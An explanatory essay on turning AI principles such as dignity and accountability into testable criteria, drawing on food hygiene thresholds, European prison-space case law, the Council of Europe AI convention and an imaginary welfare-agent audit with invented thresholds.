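# Turning AI principles into testable criteria and verifying them across borders

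## From a stated principle to a verified rule

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, pledges and inspections through which governments, companies and other bodies try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it starts from principles, which are broad statements of value, such as respect for human dignity, that do not specify what would violate them. Someone has to define a violation before an inspector can check for one, and other countries have to accept the inspector's finding before it counts for much abroad. Prison inspectors, nuclear agencies, aviation authorities and bank supervisors have worked on these problems for decades, but most of the work for AI is recent or still to be done.

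The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence belong to the very start of that process. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs private discussions on international affairs, released the ten statements at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. In September, King Charles III had brought AI leaders to Dumfries House, a stately home in Scotland. The guests included Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*), as well as people from government and civil society (D'Cruz, 2026, *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*). Ditchley then developed the text in confidential talks. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) lists contributors from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic,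 Microsoft and Amazon.

Ditchley gave service to human dignity as an aim of the whole exercise. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) sets out the ten headings in full, and the word "dignity" occurs in one of them, about "fulfilling work that contributes to human dignity". The other headings range from the fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens to "prudence at the frontier", meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

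The principle on accountability is headed "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, paraphrased this as a demand that humans always be in control, which is a different requirement. A company would show control with evidence that a named person could have stopped the system and had the time and information to do it, and accountability with evidence that somebody answers for the outcome afterwards. It could easily meet one requirement and fail the other. Lawyers often resolve ambiguity in a text by consulting the record of its drafting, but these drafters talked in confidence.

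### What would count as breaking one?

The Ditchley Foundation said its aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". It offered the principles as values and limits that people might use to judge their choices. In The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), Hassabis praised the initiative for looking beyond regulation to questions about "the values we want to live by".

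Even so, we can ask what evidence would show that a company had broken one of the principles. Thesis9 reports, at second hand from Politico, a more specific provision under the accountability heading: people should be able to appeal to a human being when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions in health, justice, education and security. Suppose a hospital uses a model from one of the contributing companies to rank patients for scans, and a patient near the bottom of the list can find nobody to appeal to. None of the ten headings settles whether a place in a queue is one of the most consequential decisions or, if it is, whether the fault lies with the hospital, which set up the queue, or with the company that sold the model.

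It is also unclear who has promised what. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, followed the BBC in calling the companies signatories, but said it was unclear how binding the principles are. Ditchley's announcement mentions only people who contributed. In it, George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with national governments, says OpenAI welcomes the principles, which commits the company to less than signing them would.

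Thesis9 makes the best case for the principles as they stand. No body checks compliance and no penalty follows a breach, but campaigners, journalists and regulators can cite the text against a company that removes every route to appeal to a human, or that aims manipulative design at children. That seems right for the missing appeal route, which an outsider can discover by trying to appeal. Manipulative design is harder to prove, because the evidence is probably in internal documents and usage data that a voluntary text gives nobody the power to demand.

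### The chain, in a sandwich shop

Food hygiene went through all this long ago, and a sandwich shop shows the steps at a size anyone can picture.

| Step | In the shop | What somebody has to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Food on sale should be safe to eat | Why safety outranks price or taste |
| Criterion | The shop keeps chilled food cold enough to slow bacteria | Why cold storage, when dirty hands also make people ill |
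| Indicator | The temperature in the fridge | Whether to measure the air or the food, and on which shelf |
| Threshold | 8 °C | Why 8 and not 5 |
| Evidence | A month of readings | Who took them, and who could have altered them |
| Verdict | Pass or fail | Whether one warm afternoon sinks the month |
| Consequence | A warning, a poor public rating, closure | Whether the penalty fits the fault and will change anything |

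A criterion is a condition, derived from the principle, that a system or organisation either meets or fails in a stated context. The context can change the result. For example, English rules let shops display chilled food above the usual temperature limit for a few hours, so a sandwich at the same temperature may be lawful on the counter and unlawful in the store room. An indicator is something an observer can measure and treat as evidence on the criterion. The threshold is the value of the indicator that separates a pass from a fail.

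Nobody can derive England's 8 °C limit from the principle that food should be safe. Bacteria multiply faster as the temperature rises, with no sudden jump at 8 °C, and colder fridges cost more to run, so someone had to weigh safety against cost and pick a number. The US Food and Drug Administration's model Food Code uses 5 °C. A fridge at 7 °C therefore passes in England and fails under the American code, although officials in both countries hold the same principle and rely on the same microbiology.

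The last link is enforcement, meaning the consequences of a finding of non-compliance, such as publicity, fines, loss of market access or sanctions. A scheme can have every earlier link but no enforcement. LaCasse describes an agreement between the White House's AI task force and the leading developers that the companies would set up partnerships for third-party evaluation by 31 December 2026. The date is a clear threshold, but it is unknown what happens to a company that misses it.

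### Measuring the wrong thing well

A thermometer accurate to a tenth of a degree may still mislead if it hangs beside the cooling fan while the chicken sits by the door. Psychologists, who study things like intelligence that can't be measured directly, call the underlying issue construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it claims to measure. This is separate from precision, since ten inspectors could agree perfectly on that thermometer's reading and all be wrong about the chicken's temperature.

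AI principles are very vulnerable to this problem because their concepts, such as dignity, fairness and accountability, are harder to measure than the temperature of chicken. For the right of appeal, an obvious indicator is the share of appeals that a human reviews. A company could score 100% by hiring one clerk to click "uphold" on several hundred cases a day, but hardly anyone would call that accountable. A better test might slip a hundred decisions already known to be wrong into the clerk's queue and count how many the clerk overturns, which would be zero for a clerk who upholds everything.

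The better test takes more work and reopens a dispute that the cruder indicator avoided, because somebody must first decide which decisions were wrong. This trade-off is common. Indicators that are easy to measure and agree on tend to be only loosely related to the concept, and a company that knows the indicator in advance can improve its score without improving anything else.

### Who checks, and what they look at

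The shop's owner, a supermarket that buys the sandwiches, or a council inspector can read the fridge thermometer. Auditors call these first-party, second-party and third-party checks. The owner knows the fridge best but has the most reason to overlook a bad reading. The supermarket has leverage because it can end the contract, but it cares about its own order and may keep quiet about what it finds. A third-party assessor is independent of both the maker and its customers, though how independent depends a good deal on who pays the assessor and who can dismiss it.

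John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said in the Ditchley Foundation's announcement that it falls to engineers to turn the principles into practice by being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing, verifying and monitoring systems as they evolve, and being able to step in when things go wrong. These are good tasks, but most of the engineers who could do them work for the developers, so unless someone arranges otherwise, the result would be first-party checking.

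An audit is a structured examination of evidence against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Skilled people who probe a model for a week without criteria may learn more than an auditor would, but they have no basis for passing or failing it. An audit can examine a product or the organisation that makes it. A food inspector, for example, can send a sandwich to the laboratory or examine how the shop trains staff, logs temperatures and handles complaints. The laboratory result covers one sandwich on one day. Examining the shop also covers the sandwiches it will make later, but risks rewarding good paperwork. The difference is especially large for AI. An audit of the organisation may never examine the model itself, while an audit of the model goes out of date quickly, because the developer may change it soon after the test and a customer may connect it to tools that the tester never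 saw.

### Across a border

Verification is how one party determines whether another is following an agreed rule. A government verifying a company on its own territory can use the law to demand documents, enter premises, question staff under oath and impose fines. No authority has such power over governments. Inspectors enter another state's facilities with that state's consent, which it can withdraw. A state may also be better than any company at hiding things, and it may be the developer or main user of the system in question.

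Checking a company from abroad falls somewhere between those situations. The mildest difficulty, as the example of the fridge at 7 °C shows, is that a certificate from one country proves little in another where the legal threshold is different. Governments deal with this through mutual recognition, in which one country accepts test results or certificates from another. It works if the two countries' rules are close enough and each trusts the other's accreditation, the formal confirmation that an auditor or laboratory is competent.

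Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle for AI than for food. The best evidence about a model is in its weights (the numbers that training produces), its training data and the developer's internal logs, and a competitor would pay a great deal for any of them. A company therefore has reason to fear a foreign auditor even if it has no safety problems to hide. National security is a further obstacle. A government that regards its leading models as strategic assets may forbid disclosure, and some test results, such as how well a model can break into computers, are dangerous to share.

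If two countries then disagree about a verdict, they have no common court to settle it, or at best a weak one. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, and only with their consent, so a company cannot be a party.

### Agreement on words

AI principles are already plentiful. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 sets of guidelines and found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. No single principle appeared in all 84, and the guidelines differed widely on what these principles meant, whom they applied to and how to carry them out.

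National lists show the same pattern. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* of international examples includes principles from New Zealand and Brazil, and both sets contain fairness, transparency, wellbeing and accountability. New Zealand's list puts accountability next to human oversight, while a bill that the Brazilian government introduced in May 2023 puts it next to "full reparation for damage". An auditor would therefore look for quite different evidence in each country, probably of a person watching the system in New Zealand and of payment to victims in Brazil.

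*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) compares AI development with medicine, because many AI guidelines borrow their form from medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that principles can work in medicine because doctors share an aim with their patients and owe them formal duties. The medical profession also has a long history of working out what good conduct is, tested methods for applying principles to cases, and bodies that can bar a doctor from practising. AI development had none of these to a comparable degree, so agreement on high-level words could hide deep disagreement about practice.

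Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, found few government policies that could be traced directly to a set of AI principles. She noted that one reason may be timing, since most of the guidelines were under two years old and policy takes time. Her counterexample began in 2019, when an expert group advising the European Commission published ethics guidelines with seven key requirements and an assessment list to help organisations apply them. The Commission tested the list through day-long interviews with 50 companies, two surveys and an online forum. It later based its proposed legal duties for high-risk AI on the seven requirements. Critics objected that industry had too much influence over the group and that the "red lines" some members had wanted were blurred. Even so, the requirements moved from principle towards law because the group wrote questions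 that a company could get wrong and the Commission checked whether companies could answer them.

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that many ethical principles for AI are already familiar, but that the institutions to put them into practice are lacking, especially international ones, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine partly supports him. But a medical board can strike off a doctor because it has a workable definition of misconduct, and a new international body for AI would need an equivalent from the start.

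Anyone who wants to know how far a particular scheme has got, whether it covers chatbots or prison cells, can ask four things about it:

1. What does it measure, and how close is that to the value in whose name it measures?
2. Who checks, who pays them, and what can they insist on seeing?
3. Do other countries accept the result, or must the work start again at each border?
4. What follows from failure, and has it ever actually followed?

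## How European courts and prison inspectors gave human dignity a measure

The Dumfries House Principles are meant to serve human dignity, which is among the hardest values to test. Yet European judges have decided cases on it for decades, and for prison cells they have arrived at a figure in square metres.

### Kant's formula and the hijacked plane

Much of the legal thinking starts from the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant. Ulgen, in *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, quotes his formula of humanity, which tells us to treat people "never simply as a means, but always at the same time as an end". The word "simply" allows us to use people as a means if we also treat them as ends. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get home, but the driver has agreed to the trip and earns a fare from it. A robber who forces the driver at gunpoint to help him escape uses him simply as a means. Kant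 thought people must be treated as ends because they can reason, and Ulgen notes the objection that this seems to exclude children and people with mental disabilities. German law avoids the problem by recognising the dignity of every human being.

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, opens by declaring human dignity inviolable. In the 1950s the jurist Günter Dürig turned Kant's formula into a test for courts, now known as the object formula, which says that the state violates dignity when it reduces a person to a mere object or a replaceable quantity. The Federal Constitutional Court adopted the formula but conceded in 1970, in a case about phone tapping, that it gives only general guidance, because the law routinely treats people as objects, for example by taxing them whether or not they agree. The court therefore asks more narrowly whether the treatment denies a person's standing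 as a subject, meaning someone who makes choices and holds rights.

The most famous case under this test concerned a law Germany passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The law allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked plane if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon. The president signed it but urged the Federal Constitutional Court to review it, according to DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* (2006). In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the court held that the state may not authorise the killing of the passengers and crew. They are already helpless in the hijackers' hands, and a state that shoots them down also treats them as objects, because it uses their deaths to save people on the ground.

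The judges called the idea that passengers consent to being shot down by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction". It made no difference that the passengers would probably die within minutes anyway, they held, because dignity does not depend on how long a person has left to live, and officials on the ground could rarely be sure that the passengers would die. A pilots' association had told the court that an interceptor crew can learn very little about what is happening on board. The judges accepted that the state owes protection to the people in the target area, but said it has to use means that the constitution permits.

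Shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers would not violate their dignity, because it would treat them as subjects responsible for what they have chosen to do. The law was still void in that case because the federation had no power to pass it, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006).

This criterion has no threshold, because the reasoning does not depend on how many passengers the plane carries or how many people are in the stadium below. The judges left open what might follow if an attack aimed to destroy the state itself.

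### Is the concept any use?

Ruth Macklin, an American bioethicist, argued in 2003 that dignity is "a useless concept in medical ethics". *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, from the President's Council on Bioethics, summarises her as arguing that people who appeal to dignity either mean something more exact, such as a patient's autonomy or the confidentiality of medical records, or are using a slogan in place of an argument. On this view, we could stop using the word without losing anything.

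Without the concept of dignity, we would lose part of the judges' reasoning in the aircraft case. German law allows parliament to limit the right to life, and the judges weighed the attackers' lives against the lives they threatened. But they refused, on grounds of dignity, to weigh the passengers' lives at all. The philosopher Linda Barclay uses an example from medicine, reported by BioEdge, to argue that dignity is also different from autonomy. Hospital staff may respect every decision a poor or homeless patient makes, but still deny the patient dignity by treating them with contempt, as a social inferior.

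In 2008, the legal scholar Christopher McCrudden raised an objection that is harder to answer. He surveyed how courts in many countries use the term "human dignity" and found agreement on a small core: every human being has intrinsic worth, others should respect it, and the state exists for the sake of individuals, not the other way round. Beyond that core, judges disagreed, and both sides of a dispute such as abortion could appeal to dignity. McCrudden still thought the term gave judges a useful language for arguing about rights, but he did not think they could find the answers in it.

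Kadioglu Kumtepe and Riley (2024), in *Digital Dignity*, accept much of this. They call dignity a "shibboleth", an idea with great moral force but no clear content, yet they still defend it. They also make the word easier to use by borrowing the philosopher Pablo Gilabert's distinction between condition dignity, which is roughly a person's basic well-being, and status dignity, which is a person's standing as an equal. Barclay's patient may be warm, fed and correctly medicated, and still suffer an injury to status dignity.

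### Dwarf-tossing and laser tag

Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, earned money by letting nightclub customers throw him onto an airbed. He wore protective clothing and had agreed to be thrown. In 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, near Paris, banned the show, and in 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld the ban, ruling that respect for human dignity is part of public order. Wackenheim took the case to the UN Human Rights Committee and argued that the ban itself violated his dignity, because dignity consisted in having a job and work was scarce for people like him. The Committee ruled against him in 2002. It found that the ban was not discriminatory, although it affected only people with dwarfism, because they were the only people who could be thrown.

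In Gilabert's terms, the show improved Wackenheim's condition, and France banned it to protect his status, or perhaps the status of everyone else with dwarfism. The object formula can support either side. Customers were using a man as a projectile, but the authorities overrode his decision about his own body and livelihood, which arguably also failed to treat him as a subject. I doubt any test could settle this until we decide whether dignity belongs to the individual, who could then waive it, or to a group, which could not.

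In 2004 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a German ban on a game that was lawful in Britain. Omega, a German company, ran a hall in Bonn where players shot at one another with laser guns, using equipment from a British supplier. The Bonn authorities banned the game as "playing at killing", and the German courts regarded simulated killing for fun as an affront to dignity. Omega objected that the ban restricted its freedom to buy services from another member state. The EU court held that such a restriction need not rest on a conception of dignity that all member states share, but the country must show a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society and go no further than necessary. The court found that Bonn had gone no further than necessary because it had banned only shooting at people.

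*Omega* suggests that a uniform international standard of dignity would be hard to achieve. Even in the EU, where a service that is lawful in one country can normally be sold in the others, a local view of dignity prevailed. A country with a stricter view could therefore reject a certificate that a product respects dignity, whether the product is a laser game or a chatbot. Countries can more realistically share a minimum standard that each is free to exceed at home.

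### From dignity to floor space

Europe has such a minimum in Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states and forbids torture and "inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment". The article does not mention dignity, but the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU's court, has held that treatment can be degrading if it shows a lack of respect for a person's dignity. Since any imprisonment involves some suffering, the Court's criterion is whether the hardship exceeds what detention makes unavoidable, but a prison governor could not measure that.

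European states set up the Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) under a 1987 convention. Refworld, the UN refugee agency's document library, describes it as "non-judicial preventive machinery". In the 1990s the committee's members, who inspect prisons, began to use a rule of thumb of 6 square metres for a single cell and 4 square metres per prisoner in a shared one, not counting the toilet area. According to the CPT's *Living space per prisoner in prison establishments* (2015), the committee had in mind western European prisons that put two people in cells of 8 or 9 square metres built for one, and eastern European dormitories such as a Romanian one where it had found 88 prisoners in about 80 square metres. Existing buildings therefore seem to have had a good deal of influence on the 4-square-metre figure.

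The CPT found that the rule worked poorly for small cells. If one person needs 6 square metres, it is doubtful that two can live decently in 8. The CPT therefore added a "desirable" standard of 6 square metres for the first prisoner and 4 for each further one, up to four people, so two should have 10 and three should have 14. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommends 3.4 square metres per person in shared accommodation, including beds and toilets, and national standards in Europe have ranged from 4 square metres in Albania to 12 in Switzerland.

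### How the inspectors work

The CPT has one member for each state in the scheme, all of them independent experts such as lawyers, doctors and prison specialists. The committee tells a government it intends to visit, but need not say which places it will inspect. Its delegation can arrive unannounced at any prison, police station or closed hospital, go anywhere inside, read the records and interview prisoners with no guard in the room, a freedom few weapons inspectors have. A government can object to a particular visit only in exceptional circumstances, such as serious disorder in the prison.

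After the visit the committee sends the government a confidential report with recommendations, and the government replies. The report is published only if the government consents, as most now do. If a state refuses to cooperate, or refuses to improve matters, the committee can issue a public statement by a two-thirds vote. It has rarely done so; examples include its statements on Turkey in 1992 and Bulgaria in 2015. It cannot fine anyone or order a prisoner's release. Confidentiality makes it easier for governments to let inspectors in, but it also lets a government keep a bad report from the public, at least for a while.

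### Muršić v Croatia

In April 2016 the CPT's president, Mykola Gnatovskyy, told Euronews (2016) that the standard of 4 square metres was "in principle legally binding" through the Strasbourg Court's case law. Six months later the Court's Grand Chamber, its highest formation, chose a standard of 3 square metres instead.

Kristijan Muršić spent 17 months in Bjelovar Prison in Croatia. For fifty days in total he had less than 3 square metres to himself, including 27 days in a row at 2.62. Some earlier rulings had treated anything under 3 square metres as a violation in itself, while others held that it created a strong presumption of one, which a government could rebut. The Grand Chamber adopted the rebuttable presumption. Its judgment, available in full on the free online law library BAILII, sorts shared cells into three bands.

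| Floor space per prisoner | Consequence under Article 3 |
|---|---|
| Under 3 m² | Strong presumption of a violation, which the government has to rebut |
| 3 to 4 m² | Space weighs heavily; a violation if other physical conditions are also poor, such as ventilation, heating, outdoor exercise or privacy in the toilet |
| Over 4 m² | No issue of space, but other conditions may still amount to a violation |

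The Court leaves out the toilet area when it measures a cell but includes the floor under the furniture, and asks whether prisoners can still move around normally. To rebut the presumption, a government normally has to show all of the following:

1. The reductions below 3 square metres were short, occasional and minor.
2. The prisoner had enough freedom of movement and adequate activities outside the cell.
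3. The prison was generally appropriate, with nothing else that made conditions worse.

Croatia lost on the 27 days. The Court compared the case with a Russian one in which it had excused 26 days at 2.97 square metres, and decided that 2.62 square metres was too little for that long. All 17 judges found a violation and awarded Muršić €1,000. Croatia won on the other 23 days, in spells of one to eight days, by ten votes to seven. It showed that he had two hours of outdoor exercise a day and three hours of free movement inside the prison, and produced photographs, floor plans and menus. Muršić's account was vague and in places inconsistent.

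The CPT had never visited the prison in Bjelovar, though a local judge had visited twelve times during Muršić's stay. The measurements came from the Croatian government's records, which Muršić did not contest. Even in a system with some of the freest inspectors in the world, the court relied largely on evidence from the government it was judging.

### The dissenters' case for 4

The majority gave two reasons for not adopting the CPT's figure. The Court has to consider all the circumstances of one person's case, while the CPT sets general standards. The CPT also aims at prevention, so it asks for more than the bare minimum. Judges Lazarova Trajkovska, De Gaetano and Grozev answered that a presumption starting at 4 square metres would leave the Court just as free to consider the circumstances. They also thought it unwise for the Court to overrule the Council of Europe's own specialists, since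 the two bodies need each other to change anything.

Judges Sajó, López Guerra and Wojtyczek argued that prisoners with 3 square metres each constantly intrude on one another's personal space, and invited anyone who doubted this to try it. They suspected that cost was the unspoken issue, and suggested giving poorer states time to adapt instead of lowering the standard. They also objected to treating Muršić's fifty days as separate periods, because a few days in a slightly larger cell bring little relief. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque went further, arguing that states and European institutions had endorsed the CPT's norms so often and so precisely that the norms had become binding law.

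The dissenters seem right that the majority's first reason does not support choosing 3 square metres rather than 4. The majority's second reason is better, because a finding under Article 3 means that a state has broken an absolute ban, while a body that only makes recommendations can ask for more. But the lower figure tends to spread. Croatian law required 4 square metres, yet Croatia's Constitutional Court had already used the Strasbourg court's figure of 3 when it assessed prison conditions.

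### Why 3 square metres is not a pass mark

The Court presumes a violation when a prisoner has less than 3 square metres of space, but the government can rebut that presumption. Muršić spent fifty days below 3 square metres, and the Court found a violation for only 27 of them. It also examined his days at 3.38 square metres before finding them acceptable. Under a fixed pass mark, all fifty days would have been violations and the days at 3.38 would have needed no further examination. The presumption puts the burden of proof on the government, which controls the prison and holds its registers and floor plans. A prisoner needs only to give a credible and reasonably detailed account to start the process.

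The presumption also works better for cases near the threshold. On some days Muršić's space fell below the minimum by only 0.01 square metres, about the area of a drinks coaster, and the Court did not decide the case on that shortfall.

The drawback is that results are harder to predict. The Court's examples of "short, occasional and minor" reductions include the case of a Russian prisoner who had about 2 square metres for 19 days, though a space one-third below the minimum is hard to call a minor reduction. Prisoners' rights groups from France and Belgium had asked the Court to accept no justification for less than 3 square metres, partly because national authorities find unclear case law hard to apply.

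Governments can also come to rely on an exception routinely. In a parliamentary answer republished on the site Parallel Parliament, the British government said that new prisons would meet the CPT's minimum of 4 square metres but that some Victorian cells might not. In such cases, it said, "other alleviating factors are found", such as time outside the cell. The CPT accepts that such factors can matter but still recommends that the prison meet the minimum. A general assurance that alleviating factors exist is much weaker than proof that a particular prisoner benefited from them.

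### What floor space leaves out

Floor space is a useful indicator because anyone with a tape measure and a list of occupants can check it, and because a lack of it tends to go with the other conditions that make a prison degrading. The CPT considers it extremely unlikely that a very overcrowded prison will also be clean, well ventilated and equipped with enough beds.

Floor space per person still measures the condition prisoners are kept in much more than their status, since it stays the same when a guard humiliates them. It also doesn't show how many people share a room. Ten people in 40 square metres have the same 4 square metres each as two people in 8, but far less privacy. The Red Cross points out that prisoners need more space the longer they are locked in each day, so 4 square metres for 23 hours a day may be worse than 3 for 12 hours. The Court's other conditions deal with part of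 this, which is a good reason not to judge by floor space alone.

### What followed in Italy, and across borders

Three years before *Muršić*, the Court had ruled against Italy in *Torreggiani*. Seven prisoners had complained that they each shared a 9-square-metre cell with two others. Hundreds of similar complaints were waiting, so the Court issued a pilot judgment, which uses one case to address a problem that many cases share. It gave Italy a year to create effective remedies.

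Italy expanded home detention and early release, and its Constitutional Court struck down a harsh drug law. The prison population fell from about 66,000 at the end of 2012 to about 54,000 two years later. Prisoners gained a way to have bad conditions stopped and to be compensated for them, with one day off their sentence for every ten spent in those conditions, or €8 a day if they had already been released. In 2014 the Committee of Ministers, in which governments supervise the European Court's judgments, welcomed "significant results", including at least 3 square metres for each detainee, according to its report as quoted in the judgment on BAILII. The Committee closed the case in 2016. By the end of 2019 Italy again had more than 60,000 prisoners.

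The consequences of failure came more from a deadline, a queue of further claims and continued supervision than from the damages. The dissenters Lazarova Trajkovska, De Gaetano and Grozev warned that awards of money can even reduce the funds a state needs to improve its prisons. Crowding continues elsewhere. The Brussels Times' *New Council of Europe report calls for improving prison conditions* describes CPT findings of less than 2 square metres per person in several places, including four people in a cell of 6 square metres, two of them on mattresses half under the bunk bed.

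The 3-square-metre figure also applies when EU countries hand over suspects and convicts to one another under the European arrest warrant. In 2016 the EU's court ruled that judges must postpone a handover if the person faces a real risk of degrading prison conditions. In *Dorobantu* (2019), about a man Romania wanted Germany to hand over, it adopted the Strasbourg court's figure and its way of measuring the space. The EU's court had let Bonn apply its own stricter idea of dignity to a British game in *Omega*, but in *Dorobantu* it held that Germany could insist only on the shared European minimum, not on any higher standard it sets for its own prisons.

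## Writing dignity criteria for an AI system

Anyone writing dignity criteria for an AI system, as the judges and inspectors did for prison cells, can start from a treaty. The Council of Europe (2024), the 46-state human rights organisation that includes the Strasbourg court, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for signature that September. Article 7 requires each party to "adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy" throughout the life of an AI system. The article is one sentence long and defines neither term.

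According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the drafters wrote the convention's principles "at a high level of generality" so that governments could apply them flexibly as circumstances change. The commentary on Article 7 is a little more specific and rules out using AI in ways that dehumanise people or reduce them to data points, which is close to the German object formula. It also rules out making a machine seem human in ways that interfere with dignity, and it treats autonomy, roughly the ability to choose freely, as one part of dignity. A legal article, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the principles can serve as tools of interpretation in human rights law, so a judge might one day cite Article 7 when applying an older rule.

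### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe's AI convention covers AI that public authorities use, including through contractors, so a welfare office is still covered if it buys its system from a company. Governments have more choice about other private uses. Norway will apply the principles to private companies, while Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures", according to their declarations in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government treaty record.

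Each party will have to report on what it has done to a Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the governments that have ratified the convention. The first report is due within two years of joining, and others must follow regularly. The conference can recommend how to interpret the convention, hold public hearings and help to settle disputes. It cannot impose penalties, and there are no international inspectors who can visit a welfare office unannounced, as the CPT can visit a prison. Each party must also assign an independent domestic body to oversee compliance.

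The convention was not yet in force in December 2026. In late October, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect three to four months later. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the fifteen member states that have signed, among them Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, must still ratify. If four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027 and the first reports would be due by the spring of 2029.

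When the EU ratified, it declared that it would apply the principles to private companies through its AI Act, but the Act doesn't define dignity either. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mention dignity in connection with manipulative AI, social scoring and automated decisions about public benefits. The Act refers to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which opens by declaring dignity inviolable but doesn't specify what would violate it.

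### Assessing a benefits agent with HUDERIA

Suppose a city welfare office receives 2,000 housing benefit claims a month and gives them to an AI agent, a system that carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision. The agent chats with claimants, collects their payslips and tenancy agreements, applies the rules and sends decisions. Human staff handle appeals. The office and all figures about it below are imaginary.

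In November 2024 the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted a method for assessing such systems. It is called HUDERIA, after the human rights, democracy and rule of law that it is meant to protect, and governments are free to use it, adapt it or ignore it. The office would go through four stages:

1. Context analysis. Officials examine what the system is for, how the supplier built it and where it will run, and list the rights it could affect. They ask whether AI is a sensible solution at all, and decide how thorough the rest of the assessment should be. Here they would note that claimants can't take their business elsewhere and that many are behind on their rent.
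2. Stakeholder engagement. Officials work out who stands to gain or lose and consult them. Former claimants might point out that the chat times out after ten minutes and deletes a half-finished claim, which is a nuisance for most people and a disaster for someone who reads slowly.
3. Risk and impact assessment. For each possible harm, assessors judge how grave it is, how many people it would affect, how hard it would be to reverse and how likely it is. A back payment can make up for a late decision but can't reverse an eviction.
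4. Mitigation. Officials try to avoid each harm. If they can't, they reduce it, then restore what people have lost, and compensate them as a last resort.

They repeat the exercise when the system or its surroundings change.

The third stage is the hardest to do consistently. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses one claim in a hundred, which affects 20 people a month, a few of whom lose their homes. It also takes an accusing tone in one conversation in four, which affects 500 people a month. The ranking of these two risks depends on how assessors weigh the gravity of the harm against the number of people affected. An earlier proposal from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, combined such scores into a single index, which makes risks easier to rank but still requires someone to choose the weights.

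HUDERIA gives the office a list of risks and a plan, but no pass mark. A year later, an auditor could check whether officials had followed the plan, but couldn't tell from the plan alone whether the agent respects dignity.

### From values to observables

*From Principles to Practice* (2020) presents a model that comes closer to a verdict. The AI Ethics Impact Group, which published the paper, was a German-led team run by the engineering association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. The model is called VCIO, for values, criteria, indicators and observables. The values are principles such as transparency, the indicators are questions, and the observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst. For example, one question is whether the developer has documented where the data came from, and the answers range from full logging to none.

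The group proposed combining the answers into a grade from A to G for each value, like the energy label on a fridge. A separate matrix sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do and how much people depend on them. A regulator could then require a B for a benefits agent but accept an E for a film recommender.

The label has six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. Dignity isn't one of them, so the office has to write its own criteria, indicators and observables for it. One criterion might be that a claimant can reach a person with the power to change a decision. The indicator would be how long this takes, and the observables might be "within two working days", "within a month", "only after a written request" and "never". The model helps the office set out these levels, but the office still has to decide which level is good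 enough.

### Five criteria for the benefits agent

The case law on dignity and the commentary on Article 7 suggest most of the criteria the office needs. If a claimant is a subject and not an object, the office must give the claimant reasons they can respond to and a person who will hear the response. The case of Barclay's patient, who received the correct treatment but was held in contempt, suggests a rule against humiliation. Respect for autonomy rules out manipulation. The warning about data points is a reason not to let software guess a claimant's feelings and use the guess against them.

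| Criterion | Indicator | Threshold (invented) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refused claimant gets the real reason | Refusals in which changing the stated fact changes the decision | 95 of 100 sampled | Copies of case files, rerun with one fact altered |
| A claimant can reach a person who can change the decision | Waiting time; planted errors that the person corrects | 9 in 10 callers within two working days; 18 of 20 errors | Assessors' test calls; decisions known to be wrong |
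| The agent does not humiliate claimants | Conversations that most of a panel of former claimants find degrading | None in 300 | Random sample of transcripts |
| The agent does not manipulate claimants into giving up | Withdrawals of valid claims, compared with claimants who get a plain form | At most 1 percentage point higher | Random assignment for three months |
| The agent does not infer emotions to judge a claim | Decisions that differ between calm and distressed versions of the same claim | None in 200 pairs | Test claims, stored data fields, the supplier's contract |

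The test for reasons is needed because a language model can write a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the outcome. If a refusal letter gives savings above the limit as the reason, the assessor lowers the savings to below the limit in a copy of the file and runs the claim again. If the system refuses the claim again, the stated reason was not the real one, or not the only one. Some claimants fail on two grounds, and the letter should then give both.

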